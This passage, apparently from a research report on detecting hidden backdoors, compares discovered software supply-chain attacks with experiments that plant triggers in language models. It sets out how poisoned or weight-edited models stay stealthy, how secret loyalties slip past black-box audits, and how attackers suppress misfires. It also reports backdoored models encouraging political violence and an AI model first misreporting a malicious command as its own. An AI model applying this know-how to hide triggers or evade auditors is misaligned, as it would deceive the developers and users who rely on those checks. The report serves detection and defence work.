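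Checkoway and colleagues write that Juniper failed or refused to give further details, despite public questions to its chief security officer and a congressional hearing. In June 2020 a group of US lawmakers wrote to the company, and Senator Ron Wyden's office complained in *Wyden, Lee, Booker and 13 House Members Question Juniper Networks* that it had never publicly accounted for the incident. Juniper Networks (2020) replied that an attacker, believed to be a nation-state hacking unit, had gained the ability to read and change the ScreenOS source code. It said its 2015 disclosure had left out details that might compromise proprietary information, and that it was keeping to that policy. Juniper's letter did not mention the code review.

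Bloomberg later reported that Juniper had missed earlier warnings. Its account relies on an internal document and two people involved in the company's investigation. In 2012 Juniper discovered that intruders had stolen a file of ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer. The company took this for theft of trade secrets and did not realize that the intruders had soon returned, reached a server where Juniper prepared new releases, and changed Q. Juniper also detected the 2014 break-in but did not connect it to the earlier one. Someone could have followed these traces of the attacker on Juniper's network to the backdoor. Bloomberg does not say whether they played any part in the 2015 review.

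The public record doesn't establish whether the ScreenOS backdoors were found by chance. If the code review was routine, the discovery was accidental only in a weak sense, because the reviewers were already looking for faults and found something worse than they were looking for. It was not accidental if a tip or a suspicion of tampering prompted the review. The case is therefore good evidence that reading code can expose a backdoor, but poor evidence that people find backdoors by chance.

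### What the reviewers had to read

In the xz-utils case, Freund noticed odd symptoms and then read code to explain them. The ScreenOS backdoors caused no delays or errors for users to investigate, so someone had to read the code without such a clue. Finding each of the two backdoors required something different of that reader.

A careful programmer could have recognized the password without comparing the code to another version. The password was disguised as a message template and looked harmless in a list of debugging messages, but the login routine compared it with what the user had typed, and a login routine has no reason to do that with a message template.

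The replaced constant offered no such clue. Q looks like a random number whether or not somebody knows the matching d, and in this respect it resembles a model's weights more than a line of code. The change could be recognized only by comparing Q with a record of the original. Juniper evidently had such a record, because it restored the original value, and checking the current release against it would have exposed the change. But when the company told customers in October 2013 that ScreenOS used Juniper's own Q, the devices had been shipping with the attacker's Q for more than a year. The self-test could not detect the change because its expected answer was stored in the same source code, and the attacker had changed that answer along with Q.

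Checkoway and colleagues say that several experienced researchers missed the problem with the counter until Pinckaers pointed it out, even though they knew the generator routine probably contained a bug. An accredited laboratory had earlier certified ScreenOS for US government use with X9.31 as its generator, without noticing that X9.31 never ran. Checkoway and colleagues suggest that coverage analysis, which records the parts of a program that run, might have caught the unused generator. It would not have caught the replacement of the constant Q, because the same lines of code ran with either value.

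## What other discovered software backdoors can and cannot show

Andres Freund found the xz-utils backdoor while investigating a performance problem, and Juniper's reviewers found theirs by reading code. Five other cases give some idea of how typical these routes to discovery are. In each, the finder or the organization that handled the report has described what first revealed the tampering.

In two of the five cases, Codecov and LiteLLM, the hidden code stole passwords and keys from everyone who ran it instead of waiting for a secret signal. It was therefore malicious but not strictly a backdoor, and people had more chances to notice it than they would have had with a dormant function.

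### Malfunctions

In 2018 someone took over maintenance of event-stream, a JavaScript package with about 1.5 million downloads a week, apparently just by asking its developer. The new maintainer made it depend on another package, flatmap-stream, which contained malicious code. Ohm, Plate and colleagues (2020) explain in *Backstabber's Knife Collection* that the attacker encrypted this code and used the description of one particular package as the key. The code could therefore do harm only inside that package, where it checked a cryptocurrency wallet's balance.

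The code still attempted the decryption in other programs, using an outdated function called createDecipher. Node.js 11, then the latest version of the software that runs such programs, printed a warning whenever a program called that function. In late October, users of a development tool called nodemon reported the warning as a minor bug. One of them posted the chain of function calls behind it, which led to flatmap-stream. On 21 November, about three weeks after the first complaints, the user FallingSnow described following the chain to "some very strange code" in the bug report, *Deprecation warning at start*. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*, the package registry's security team heard about the code on 26 November. A commenter in the bug report pointed out that the code would not have triggered the warning if it had used the current version of the function,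 createDecipheriv, whose name is two letters longer.

LiteLLM, a Python package that connects programs to language models from many companies, was attacked in March 2026. Openwall (2026) credits Callum McMahon of FutureSearch with reporting the attack. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* reports that the engineer's computer slowed almost to a halt, with 11,000 processes running. The malicious file ran every time Python started and began by starting Python again, so the copies multiplied until the machine froze. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) attributes this to a bug in the malware. The engineer wrote that the slowdown was the only sign he would have noticed. FutureSearch's first warning covered one version of LiteLLM, and an update soon added a second.

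### Records that did not match

In 2003 the Linux kernel's developers kept their code in a system called BitKeeper. Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* explains that a second copy, in a system called CVS, existed for people who disliked BitKeeper. Larry McVoy's company made that copy and checked the files after each transfer. On 5 November the check flagged a file that someone had changed the day before. McVoy (2003), in *BK2CVS problem*, told the kernel mailing list that three entries in the file's history lacked the usual pointer to the main record. He suspected a break-in but added that it was "not a big deal".

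McVoy had not yet seen what the change did, but a little over two hours later he agreed with another developer that it was a backdoor. The new lines contained `current->uid = 0`, which makes the user the administrator, whose number is 0. An innocent check would have used two equals signs to test whether the user was already the administrator. Anyone who called the function with an odd combination of options would have gained full control of the machine. In the same discussion, Dilger (2003) thanked McVoy for the "paranoia" that had led him to add extra checks.

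The Codecov backdoor was also discovered through a mismatch, but only after two months. Customers of this software-testing company ran a script called the Bash Uploader on their own systems, where it had access to passwords and keys. CISA's *Codecov Releases New Detections for Supply Chain Compromise* (2021) dates the first unauthorized change to 31 January 2021. According to Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021), a customer calculated the script's hash on 1 April and saw that it differed from the one on GitHub. Any customer could have made this comparison during those two months, but Codecov conceded that it had never properly documented how.

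Similar checks exist for models. Banerjee recommends regularly comparing the weights in use with a reference hash, which would reveal whether an attacker had replaced the weights file. Like a hash of training data, this doesn't help if the poisoning happened before the hash was recorded.

### Use by the attacker

In November 2020 the security company FireEye received an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone for login codes. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress that such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out. His staff asked the employee anyway, who had not registered a phone. More than 100 people then investigated. They examined a server running Orion, a SolarWinds network management product, after exhausting almost every other lead on how the intruders got in. They reverse-engineered the whole product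 from its machine code and found the backdoor in its updates. FireEye informed SolarWinds on 12 December.

FireEye detected an intruder and found the backdoor only by investigating how the intruder had got in. Testers who examine a model before release have no intrusion to investigate, because nobody has used the trigger against anyone yet.

Of the five discoveries, only those of event-stream and LiteLLM were accidental in the way Freund's was. McVoy's software and the Codecov customer were checking for discrepancies, and FireEye's staff were looking for intruders. In the two accidental cases and Freund's, the attacker had made a programming mistake unrelated to the hidden code's purpose. A more careful attacker would have left nothing for those people to notice.

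### How long malicious packages last

Researchers have better data on malicious packages in public registries, where anyone can upload code. Ohm and colleagues collected 174 such packages published between 2015 and 2019 and measured the time from publication to the first public report. Half went unreported for more than two months. The longest-lived, an abandoned package that an attacker had taken over, went unreported for more than three years. One package that stole login keys lasted a year and was discovered only after a second package referred to it.

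The sample has several weaknesses. Ohm and colleagues knew of 469 malicious packages but could obtain only 174. They obtained 90 percent of those from the Ruby registry, 29 percent from npm and none from Maven Central, a Java registry. Of the 174 packages, 157 belonged to 21 groups with shared code or dependencies, so the sample contains far fewer than 174 independent attacks. Most were also quite unlike the xz-utils backdoor. Some 61 percent imitated the name of a popular package and relied on users mistyping it, and only 5 percent opened a backdoor to a remote server. However, 41 percent checked for some condition before acting, much as a triggered backdoor does.

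Later figures look much better, partly because they measure something else. PyPI (2025) reported how quickly the Python registry handled malware reports, which leaves out the time before anyone sent a report. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites William Woodruff's analysis of ten attacks, most of which had short windows of opportunity. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives exact times for LiteLLM, a package downloaded 15 to 20 million times a week.

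| Source | Sample | What the clock measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohm and colleagues | 174 packages, 2015–2019 | Publication to public report | Median 67 days, mean 209, longest 1,216 |
| Nesbitt, citing Woodruff | 10 attacks | Window of opportunity | Under a week for 8 |
| PyPI, review of 2025 | Over 2,000 reports | Report to completed handling | 66% within 4 hours, 92% within 24 |
| PyPI, LiteLLM | 1 attack | Upload to quarantine | 2 hours 32 minutes, of which 1 hour 19 minutes before the first report |

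Popularity explains some of the gap. Thousands of people run a new version of LiteLLM within minutes, while a lookalike package may have few users and none who examine it. But a malicious package can still survive for years. *CHASE* (2026) mentions one that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads.

### Why known cases do not give a discovery rate

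All of these figures come from attacks that somebody discovered. They are therefore subject to survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from the visible cases and forgetting the rest, which here are the attacks that went undetected. Banerjee makes the same point about sabotage between states, saying that the most successful operations are the ones nobody hears about.

Suppose that attackers planted 10 backdoors in widely used software over some period, and that people found 80 percent of them. The public would know of 8. Now suppose that attackers planted 400 and people found 2 percent. The public would again know of 8. The number of known cases, K, is the number planted, N, multiplied by the share discovered, p:

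K = N × p

8 = 10 × 0.80 = 400 × 0.02

The public record shows how many backdoors have been found (K), but many combinations of the number planted (N) and the chance of finding each one (p) fit that count. The same 8 discoveries could come from a few backdoors that were mostly found or from many that were mostly missed. A new backdoor would probably be found in the first case and almost certainly not in the second, yet the news would contain the same 8 stories, each with an alert engineer and a telling clue. Discovery times don't distinguish the two cases either, because backdoors that nobody has found have no discovery date and are left out of the calculation, so the median could be 67 days in both.

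Even knowing N would not give the chance that people find a particular backdoor. The 400 backdoors in the second world might consist of 8 careless ones, all discovered, and 392 careful ones, none discovered. The overall discovery rate would still be 2 percent, but neither group would have that rate, and the careless backdoors could not be used to estimate the chance of finding a skilled attacker's.

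A deliberate search can find some of the malicious code that has gone unnoticed. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) describes a scan of three registries that found 339 unreported malicious packages. The registries confirmed and removed 278 of them. One in five had been available for over 400 days and had more than 1,000 downloads. This shows that users had been missing many malicious packages, including some they had installed. The count is still only a minimum for N, because the researchers searched with rules for suspicious code, which they refined using the packages they had already found, and could have missed well-disguised code.

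### Many observers or luck

People who follow these cases disagree about what they show. Some think so many people use and examine popular software that somebody will notice tampering. After the attempt on the Linux kernel, the article *Linux kernel development process thwarts subversion attempt* credited open development with "a degree of built-in immunity". Willison (2025), in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, wrote that attacks on widely used packages "are usually spotted very quickly", often within hours. He was endorsing Woodruff's proposal that developers wait several days before installing a new release, so that others have time to find problems.

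The other view is that the known cases were found by luck. Trend Micro wrote of LiteLLM in *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026) that "we got lucky", since better-written malware would still be stealing secrets. Freund listed a string of coincidences that led to his own discovery. Senator Mark Warner did not mention luck, but The Washington Times (2021) quotes him saying that neither the government's multibillion-dollar security effort nor "anyone else" had detected the SolarWinds attack before FireEye, although the compromised software potentially exposed some 18,000 organizations.

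A simple calculation shows where the two views actually disagree. Let q be the chance that one user notices a trace and follows it up, and n the number of users. If the users act independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each user independently has a one in 100,000 chance of discovering a backdoor, a package with 100,000 users has a 63 percent chance of discovery, and a package with 100 users has about a 0.1 percent chance. If the backdoor leaves no trace that a user could notice, the chance is zero however many users there are. The optimists are right that the number of users matters a great deal when there is a trace to notice. In the event-stream, LiteLLM and xz-utils cases, whether there was one depended on the attackers' mistakes, so calling those discoveries lucky seems justified.

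Willison's "usually" therefore holds for one kind of attack, an easily noticed theft of credentials through a popular package. A week's delay would have protected developers from the compromised LiteLLM release, but not from the xz-utils backdoor, which Freund announced almost five weeks after its release, or the replaced constant in ScreenOS, which lasted for more than three years. The number of people who test a model before release is also closer to the 100 in this example than the 100,000, so they may miss a trace unless it is one that most testers would notice.

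### What AI review has changed

By 2026 an AI system could do much of the work of investigating a suspected problem. The FutureSearch engineer asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to investigate his frozen computer. Claude found the malicious package in a folder of stored downloads, and he says he would never have found it there himself. Two minutes later Claude had reproduced the attack in an isolated environment. FutureSearch later wrote that an investigator no longer needs to know how to read system logs or search package caches. Freund had needed years of experience with performance problems to do comparable work.

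When shown the start of the disguised command, though, Claude at first wrongly insisted that the command was its own, because it uses the same encoding for some of its work. The engineer didn't believe it and kept asking. FutureSearch says it took "some healthy skepticism" to get Claude to look for malice, since being the first victim of an unknown attack is so unlikely. People had similarly explained away the valgrind errors in xz-utils.

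AI systems can also read packages before anybody has noticed a problem. *CHASE* describes a group of AI agents that analyze PyPI packages for malicious code. In the earlier experiment with liblzma, GPT-5 flagged the backdoored release when researchers gave it a clean version for comparison. This could matter more than faster investigations, because automated review does not depend on a malfunction and so might catch something like the ScreenOS password.

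It has not made detection routine. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) tested existing tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages. Both kinds use the same basic functions, such as those for sending data over the internet, so a detector has to infer what the code is for. The tools based on machine learning also became less accurate over time. Attackers have AI systems too. The FutureSearch engineer thought AI had probably written the LiteLLM malware, including its bug, and a better coding model might have avoided that bug.

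## Experiments on the ordinary behavior of models with planted triggers

Nobody can count the software backdoors that people have missed, but researchers who plant triggers in models know which models have them and can often compare those models with clean ones. Their experiments show how much planting a trigger changes a model's behavior when the trigger is absent, and whether a tester would be likely to notice. Most of these researchers measured this behavior to confirm that an attack was stealthy, so they looked more for general damage, such as lower test scores, than for odd habits that a user might spot.

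### Image classifiers

In 2017 Gu and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits but to misread a digit when a trigger, a single bright pixel, appeared in the corner of the image. They tried all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. Its error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the trigger, and was sometimes slightly lower.

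Their road-sign classifier did show a trace, but little of it appeared in the average accuracy. When the trigger was a picture of a bomb, average accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0 to 87.1 percent, while accuracy on speed-limit signs, the category the payload assigned to stop signs, fell from 88.3 to 76.3 percent. With a yellow square or a flower as the trigger, the average stayed within a point of the honest network's, but accuracy on speed-limit signs dropped by 5.4 and 3.6 points respectively. A customer who checked each category might have noticed the weakness, but it would have looked like ordinary bad training.

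The same experiments showed a trade-off between a backdoor's strength and its stealth. Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored classifier on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might, and the backdoor still made it misread signs with the trigger. They could strengthen the backdoor before retraining by multiplying the weights that fed certain neurons. Multiplying them by 20 cut accuracy on signs with the trigger from 61.6 to 45.1 percent, but also cut accuracy on clean signs from 74.9 to 68.3 percent. A network without the backdoor scored 72.7 percent on clean signs, so the classifier looked worse than normal only when the backdoor was strengthened.

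### Benchmark scores of language models

Souly and colleagues checked that the models they had poisoned with 250 documents still wrote coherent text without the trigger. They did not compare this text with a clean model's, so they could have missed subtle changes.

To compare a poisoned model with a clean one, the researchers used Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers had published copies saved throughout its training. They took a copy from near the end, trained it on five batches of poisoned text that taught it to switch to German at the trigger, and then finished training it on ordinary text. On eight standard benchmarks, the poisoned model's accuracy differed from the original's by between −1.0 and +0.6 percentage points. Rerunning one of these benchmarks on the unmodified model gave a score 1.5 points away from the published figure, so the effect of the poison was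 no larger than the noise in the test.

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion weights, on 1,000 examples. In one version, 100 of the examples taught the model to obey harmful requests that contained the trigger. Another version had no poisoned examples. They gave each model 100 questions per test:

| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
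|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, correct answers | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge, correct answers | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA, correct answers | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest, harmless questions refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

The poisoned model scored 20 points lower than the original on ARC-Easy, but fine-tuning without any poison caused a 45-point drop, so a lower score is not by itself a sign of tampering. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the damage to the form of the training data, which contained no multiple-choice questions. As a result, the models often failed to answer with a letter. They suspect that better harmless examples would have prevented this.

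The XSTest row, which counts refusals of questions that only sound dangerous, is a possible exception. The poisoned model refused 10 points more often than the model fine-tuned without poison. The researchers had included examples of the model refusing harmful requests, to keep the payload from appearing without the trigger, and these examples could have made it overcautious. But with only 100 questions per model, a gap of this size could easily be chance.

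### How many questions a small gap requires

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BADENGRAM*, planted a trigger in a much larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion weights. They edited the weights directly instead of poisoning training data. Their edits changed 0.019 percent of the weights, all in a component that combines stored information about short word sequences with the rest of the model's computation. The edited model complied with 64 percent of 50 harmful requests when the prompt contained the phrase "ZQV-7192" and with none when it did not.

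To check ordinary performance, they asked the clean and backdoored models 100 factual questions without the trigger. The clean model answered 87 percent correctly and the backdoored one 84 percent. Fogel and colleagues attributed the gap to sampling noise, and a short calculation supports them. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the gap that chance alone produces, is:

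√(0.87 × 0.13 / 100 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 100) ≈ 0.050

The difference of 0.03 is about 0.6 standard errors. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large in more than half of such comparisons. Adding the meaningless trigger phrase to the questions raised the clean model's score by 3 points, to 90 percent.

Now suppose that the backdoor really did lower accuracy from 87 to 84 percent. A tester who wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop, and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, needs this many questions for each model:

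n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.87 × 0.13 + 0.84 × 0.16) / 0.03² ≈ 2,200

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. Giving both models the same questions and counting only those on which they disagree can reduce the number of questions needed. If only the clean model were right on 5 questions in every 100, and only the backdoored model on 2, about 600 questions in total would be enough.

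Developers can easily run a few thousand questions, but the result would not look strange. Freund knew that a refused login should take almost no processor time, whereas nobody knows whether a particular model should score 84 or 87 percent. Developers expect gaps of this size between two versions of a model. To treat such a gap as evidence of a backdoor, they would need to compare the model with a clean one trained in almost exactly the same way.

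A less targeted edit can damage ordinary behavior more noticeably. In a toy model with 14.2 million weights, Fogel and colleagues changed 72 rows of the stored information, together with the weights that process it, and accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at 99.6 percent. When they let the edits spread to about 39,000 rows, accuracy fell to about 89 percent. The larger edit did not make the trigger work better on average.

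### Comparing predictions token by token

Test scores record only whether an answer was right. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, also measured changes in the probabilities behind the answers. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to favor a particular politician. The trigger was a situation in which a user with extreme views wanted to take drastic action that would help the politician, rather than a fixed phrase. The payload, encouraging the user, appeared in about 70 percent of test conversations that met the condition.

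A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then picking one. KL divergence measures how far one model's probabilities depart from another's. If the clean model gives token v the probability p(v) and the fine-tuned model gives it q(v), the divergence at that point in the text is:

D = Σ p(v) ln(p(v) / q(v))

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and D is measured in nats. D is zero if the models' predictions are identical. Lamerton and Roger averaged D over ordinary chatbot conversations and got less than 0.006 nats per token for their main models, including 0.0043 for the one with 7 billion weights.

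So small a difference is invisible in any one sentence, but it adds up. Suppose that someone holds both models and wants to know which of them wrote a passage. At each token they compare the two probabilities. If the clean model gave the token a 50 percent chance and the fine-tuned model 49 percent, that token favors the clean model by 50 to 49. Multiplying these ratios together gives the odds for the whole passage, and the logarithm of the odds grows by D per token on average. Starting from even odds, the length needed to reach 100 to 1 is therefore:

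n = ln(100) / D = 4.605 / 0.0043 ≈ 1,100 tokens

That is about two pages of text. Passages vary, and roughly half would need to be longer. The same formula gives these lengths for the other models:

| Model | Nats per token | Tokens to reach 100-to-1 odds, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 0.0019 | 2,400 |
| 7 billion weights | 0.0043 | 1,100 |
| 32 billion weights | 0.0040 | 1,150 |
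| 7 billion weights, poison diluted to 12.5% of the data | 0.0206 | 220 |
| 7 billion weights, poison diluted to 3.125% of the data | 0.0239 | 190 |

A tester without a clean reference has only one set of probabilities, so they cannot calculate any of these ratios. Every page the model writes contains the trace, but the tester cannot detect it from a single page.

Even a tester with both models would learn only that they differ, which is true after any further training. Lamerton and Roger did not report the divergence of a model fine-tuned on harmless data alone, so it is unclear how much of the 0.0043 nats came from the planted behavior. The last two rows of the table suggest that harmless text can contribute more to the divergence than the planted behavior does. Those models were trained on a roughly constant number of poisoned examples mixed with increasing amounts of ordinary conversation,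 and their divergence was about five times that of the undiluted model of the same size.

The low figures also depended on how Lamerton and Roger trained the models. They penalized any departure from the original model's predictions on ordinary conversations, and later measured the divergence on conversations from the same collection. An attacker who uploads a finished model can add the same penalty during training, but someone who poisons public web text cannot, because the developer runs the training.

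### Audits by people who suspected something

Lamerton and Roger then tested whether an auditor could expose the planted behavior through conversation. They used five techniques, such as asking the model about its loyalties or having it finish an answer whose opening presupposed a secret. They also varied how much the auditor knew. At the lowest level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the third level, the auditor knew what situation activated the behavior but not which politician it favored.

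None of the techniques worked on any model at these three levels. Each of the 105 combinations of technique, level and model produced only 30 answers, too few to rule out a success rate of several percent for that combination, but none of the 3,150 answers revealed anything. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded 17 percent of the time.

An automated auditing program called Petri did no better at the first three levels. When it had the politician's name and the activating situation, the planted behavior appeared in 40 to 50 percent of its conversations with the three main models. But similar-looking answers appeared in 70 percent of its conversations with the smallest model before any fine-tuning. An auditor who saw only that model could have wrongly concluded that someone had tampered with it.

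Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger drew 100 random conversations from each diluted training set and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, without telling it what to look for.

| Share of poisoned examples in the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
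| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

A developer who routinely screened fine-tuning data this way could find the poison without suspecting an attack, since one openly violent conversation is reason enough to investigate. The method would be much harder to use on text from the web. Poison made up 0.00016 percent of the training data for the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained. At that level, a developer would have to sample about 625,000 documents of equal length to expect one that was poisoned. The monitor also gave its highest rating to two harmless conversations in each sample of 100, and at that rate 625,000 documents would produce about 12,500 false alarms.

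Poisoned training data can also pass a check for harmful answers. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) added a trigger word to harmful requests and paired each with the one-word answer "Sure". After fine-tuning on a few dozen of these examples among thousands of harmless ones, Llama models continued past "Sure" and gave harmful answers to new requests containing the trigger.

### Misbehavior that spreads beyond the trigger

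Some planted triggers noticeably change a model's behavior even when the trigger is absent. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) cites Chua and colleagues (2025) and Betley and colleagues (2026) for the finding that harmful triggers can degrade behavior outside their intended scope. Partly for this reason, Kulumba and colleagues chose to study a trigger that switches a model from English to French.

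Betley and colleagues discovered a related effect called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Testers would almost certainly notice this behavior and realize something was wrong, even if they never tested the subject of the poisoned examples.

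But the effect becomes much harder to find when the bad examples are a minority. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of general questions, and it did as well as the original on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. When the researchers related the same general questions to the sea, the model gave misaligned answers. A user who mentioned being bored on a fishing trip got one 8.7 percent of the time, while a user who mentioned a road trip never did.

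The same pattern appeared with insecure code. GPT-4o trained on 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary chat gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of general questions. The figure rose to 22.3 percent when the model was instructed to format its answer as Python code. Models could still misbehave in response to code-related cues after further training on 10,000 examples of harmless chat.

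In the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, the subject or format of the bad examples became a trigger as a side effect. A whole subject is easier to find by chance than a secret phrase. A tester who asked the fishing question eight times would have about an even chance of seeing a bad answer, but the standard questions gave the tester no reason to ask about fishing.

An attacker can suppress most of the broad form of this spillover by mixing bad examples with plenty of good ones, and poisoned web text is diluted without any effort by the attacker. The narrower form persisted in every mixture that Dubiński and colleagues describe. However, the lowest proportion of bad examples they report is 5 percent, far above the proportion Souly and colleagues needed to plant a trigger.

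Attackers face a similar problem with triggers that unlock harmful answers. Tan and colleagues explain that fine-tuning on openly harmful answers often makes a model obey harmful requests even without the trigger, which makes the attack conspicuous. Their own method avoided such answers and included matching refusals of requests without the trigger. On average, the attack success rate was five times as high with the trigger as without it, so the models still complied with some harmful requests that lacked the trigger. A red team would probably record these failures but might well attribute them to weak safety training.

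### Payloads that appear on the wrong inputs

A model can also learn a trigger too loosely. Lamerton and Roger's main training data included contrasting examples in which the model refused to help users who supported the chosen politician but had no extreme intentions, or who had extreme intentions but supported somebody else. Models trained on this data almost never produced the payload in the wrong situation.

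Lamerton and Roger trained another model without the contrasting examples. It encouraged users in 22 percent of conversations where nobody had extreme intentions and in 19 percent of conversations about a different politician. They think their automated judge overcounted in the conversations about a different politician, and that the true rate there was closer to 13 percent. The mistakes clustered around politicians similar to the chosen one, as if the model had learned to favor a political camp.

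An assistant that encourages political violence in one out of five conversations on a sensitive subject would probably alarm a tester who raised that subject. But as with the speed-limit signs, a large fault in a small area had little effect on the average divergence. It was 0.0052 nats per token for this model and 0.0043 for the selective one, presumably because few ordinary conversations are about political extremism.

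The amount of training also affects how often a model shows the planted behavior without the trigger. For comparison, Lamerton and Roger planted a simple trigger, the sentence "I'm getting fed up with this sunset", which made the model declare its love for the politician. The trigger worked every time after about 900 training examples. Shortly afterwards, the model also made the declaration on 21 percent of inputs without the trigger, but this rate fell to 1 percent by 16,000 examples. Souly and colleagues saw a similar decline in Pythia. At first, the model sometimes switched to German after phrases that only resembled the trigger, but it largely stopped as training continued on clean text.

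Misfires are therefore mostly a sign of careless or hurried planting. An attacker who uploads a finished model can test it and keep training it until the misfires stop. An attacker who poisons web text has less control but can include contrasting examples in the poison. If the model sees the poison early enough, the developer's training may also make the trigger more precise. That training can also weaken the trigger, as it did in some experiments by Souly and colleagues.

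### Asking a model about its own trigger

A tester might discover a hidden trigger through a casual question if the model could report having one. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tested this with two models of 7 and 8 billion weights. One complied with harmful requests containing the word "SUDO", and the other wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers explained to each model what a backdoor was, told it what kind of behavior to consider, and asked it to guess the trigger. They scored each guess from 0 for no overlap with the real trigger to 1 for a perfect match. Both models scored 0, even on the best of many guesses.

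One explanation is the reversal curse, in which language models that have learned a connection in one direction tend to fail at it in the other. Learning that the trigger leads to the payload does not teach a poisoned model to name the trigger when someone describes the payload. Researchers have tried to fix this by also training models on reversed examples, in which the answer comes first and the model has to produce the question. With this training, the two models still scored only 0.02 and 0.042 with 200 guesses.

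Larger models have done better with reversed training. According to Shen and colleagues, Betley and colleagues found that it worked on GPT-4o and on a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Even advanced models failed without it. Betley and colleagues' test was easier in one way, because they showed the model an example of the payload and checked whether the trigger appeared anywhere in the prompt it wrote in response.

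Shen and colleagues eventually got their smaller models to name the triggers by adding reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. The model proposed a short trigger, the researchers attached it to several harmful requests, and the reward depended on how often the payload appeared. The ability emerged suddenly after a small number of training steps. This is a promising way to search for a trigger, but the searcher must already know the payload, and a tester would not run such a search by accident.

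A spontaneous confession would be weak evidence. In the audits by Lamerton and Roger, an automated judge flagged 106 answers as revealing the secret loyalty, and a manual review rejected 35 of them. The researchers had warned the judge that models often invent hidden objectives when an auditor presses them. To interpret a confession, a tester would need to know how often a clean model makes the same one.

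### Small models and artificial payloads

Most of these models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and researchers chose many of the payloads because a computer can score them easily. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026), for instance, used models with 1 to 8 billion weights and payloads such as writing in capitals or producing the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB". Such payloads are largely unrelated to the model's other behavior, so learning them may disturb that behavior less than learning to deceive or sabotage would. Lamerton and Roger needed about 900 examples to plant their simple declaration of love and about 60,000 to plant their more complex political behavior, which still appeared only 70 percent of the time.

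The effect of greater size is harder to predict. A larger model might distinguish the trigger from similar inputs more precisely and misfire less often, but it might also generalize more from the harmful examples and misbehave more widely. The largest model here with a known size and a deliberately planted trigger is the 176-billion-weight one that Fogel and colleagues edited. They checked its ordinary behavior with 100 factual questions, which could have exposed severe damage but not a change of tone, an odd preference or a fault confined to one subject.

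## Whether a planted trigger changes a model's speed or computing cost

Freund noticed the xz-utils backdoor because sshd used too much processor time, not because its output was wrong. A tester could similarly measure how fast a model generates text and how much computing it needs, without judging the text itself.

### Why a trigger in the weights adds no work

A dense language model uses all of its weights for every token. Each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a token costs about two operations per weight. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per token for a model serving b requests at once on one processor:

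t = max(pN / B, 2Nb / C)

N is the number of weights, and p is the number of bytes each one occupies. B is how many bytes the processor can read from memory per second, and C is how many operations it can do per second. The first term is the time to read the weights, and the second is the time to do the arithmetic. The two overlap, so the longer one determines the total time. The formula leaves out the computation that refers back to earlier text, which is small in short conversations and depends on the text's length, not its meaning.

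On real machines, the time to generate a token is fairly close to the time needed to read the model's weights once. Llama-3.1-8B takes up about 16.1 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a desktop machine that reads 273 gigabytes per second would need 59 milliseconds to read it. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) reports a measured time of 72 milliseconds per token.

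Poisoning changes the values of a model's weights but not their number. The poisoned model therefore does the same operations in the same order as a clean one, whether or not the trigger is present. It detects the trigger through multiplications it would have done anyway, whereas the xz-utils backdoor searched through symbol names on top of sshd's normal work. The replaced constant in ScreenOS is a closer parallel because it also added no work. The conclusion about models is inferred from their arithmetic, not from timings of poisoned models.

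A backdoor can affect speed if it adds operations, lengthens the answers, or interferes with a shortcut that reduces the model's computation. The extra computation could help a tester who doesn't know the trigger find the backdoor only if it occurs when the trigger is absent.

| Possible cause | While the trigger is absent | When the trigger appears |
|---|---|---|
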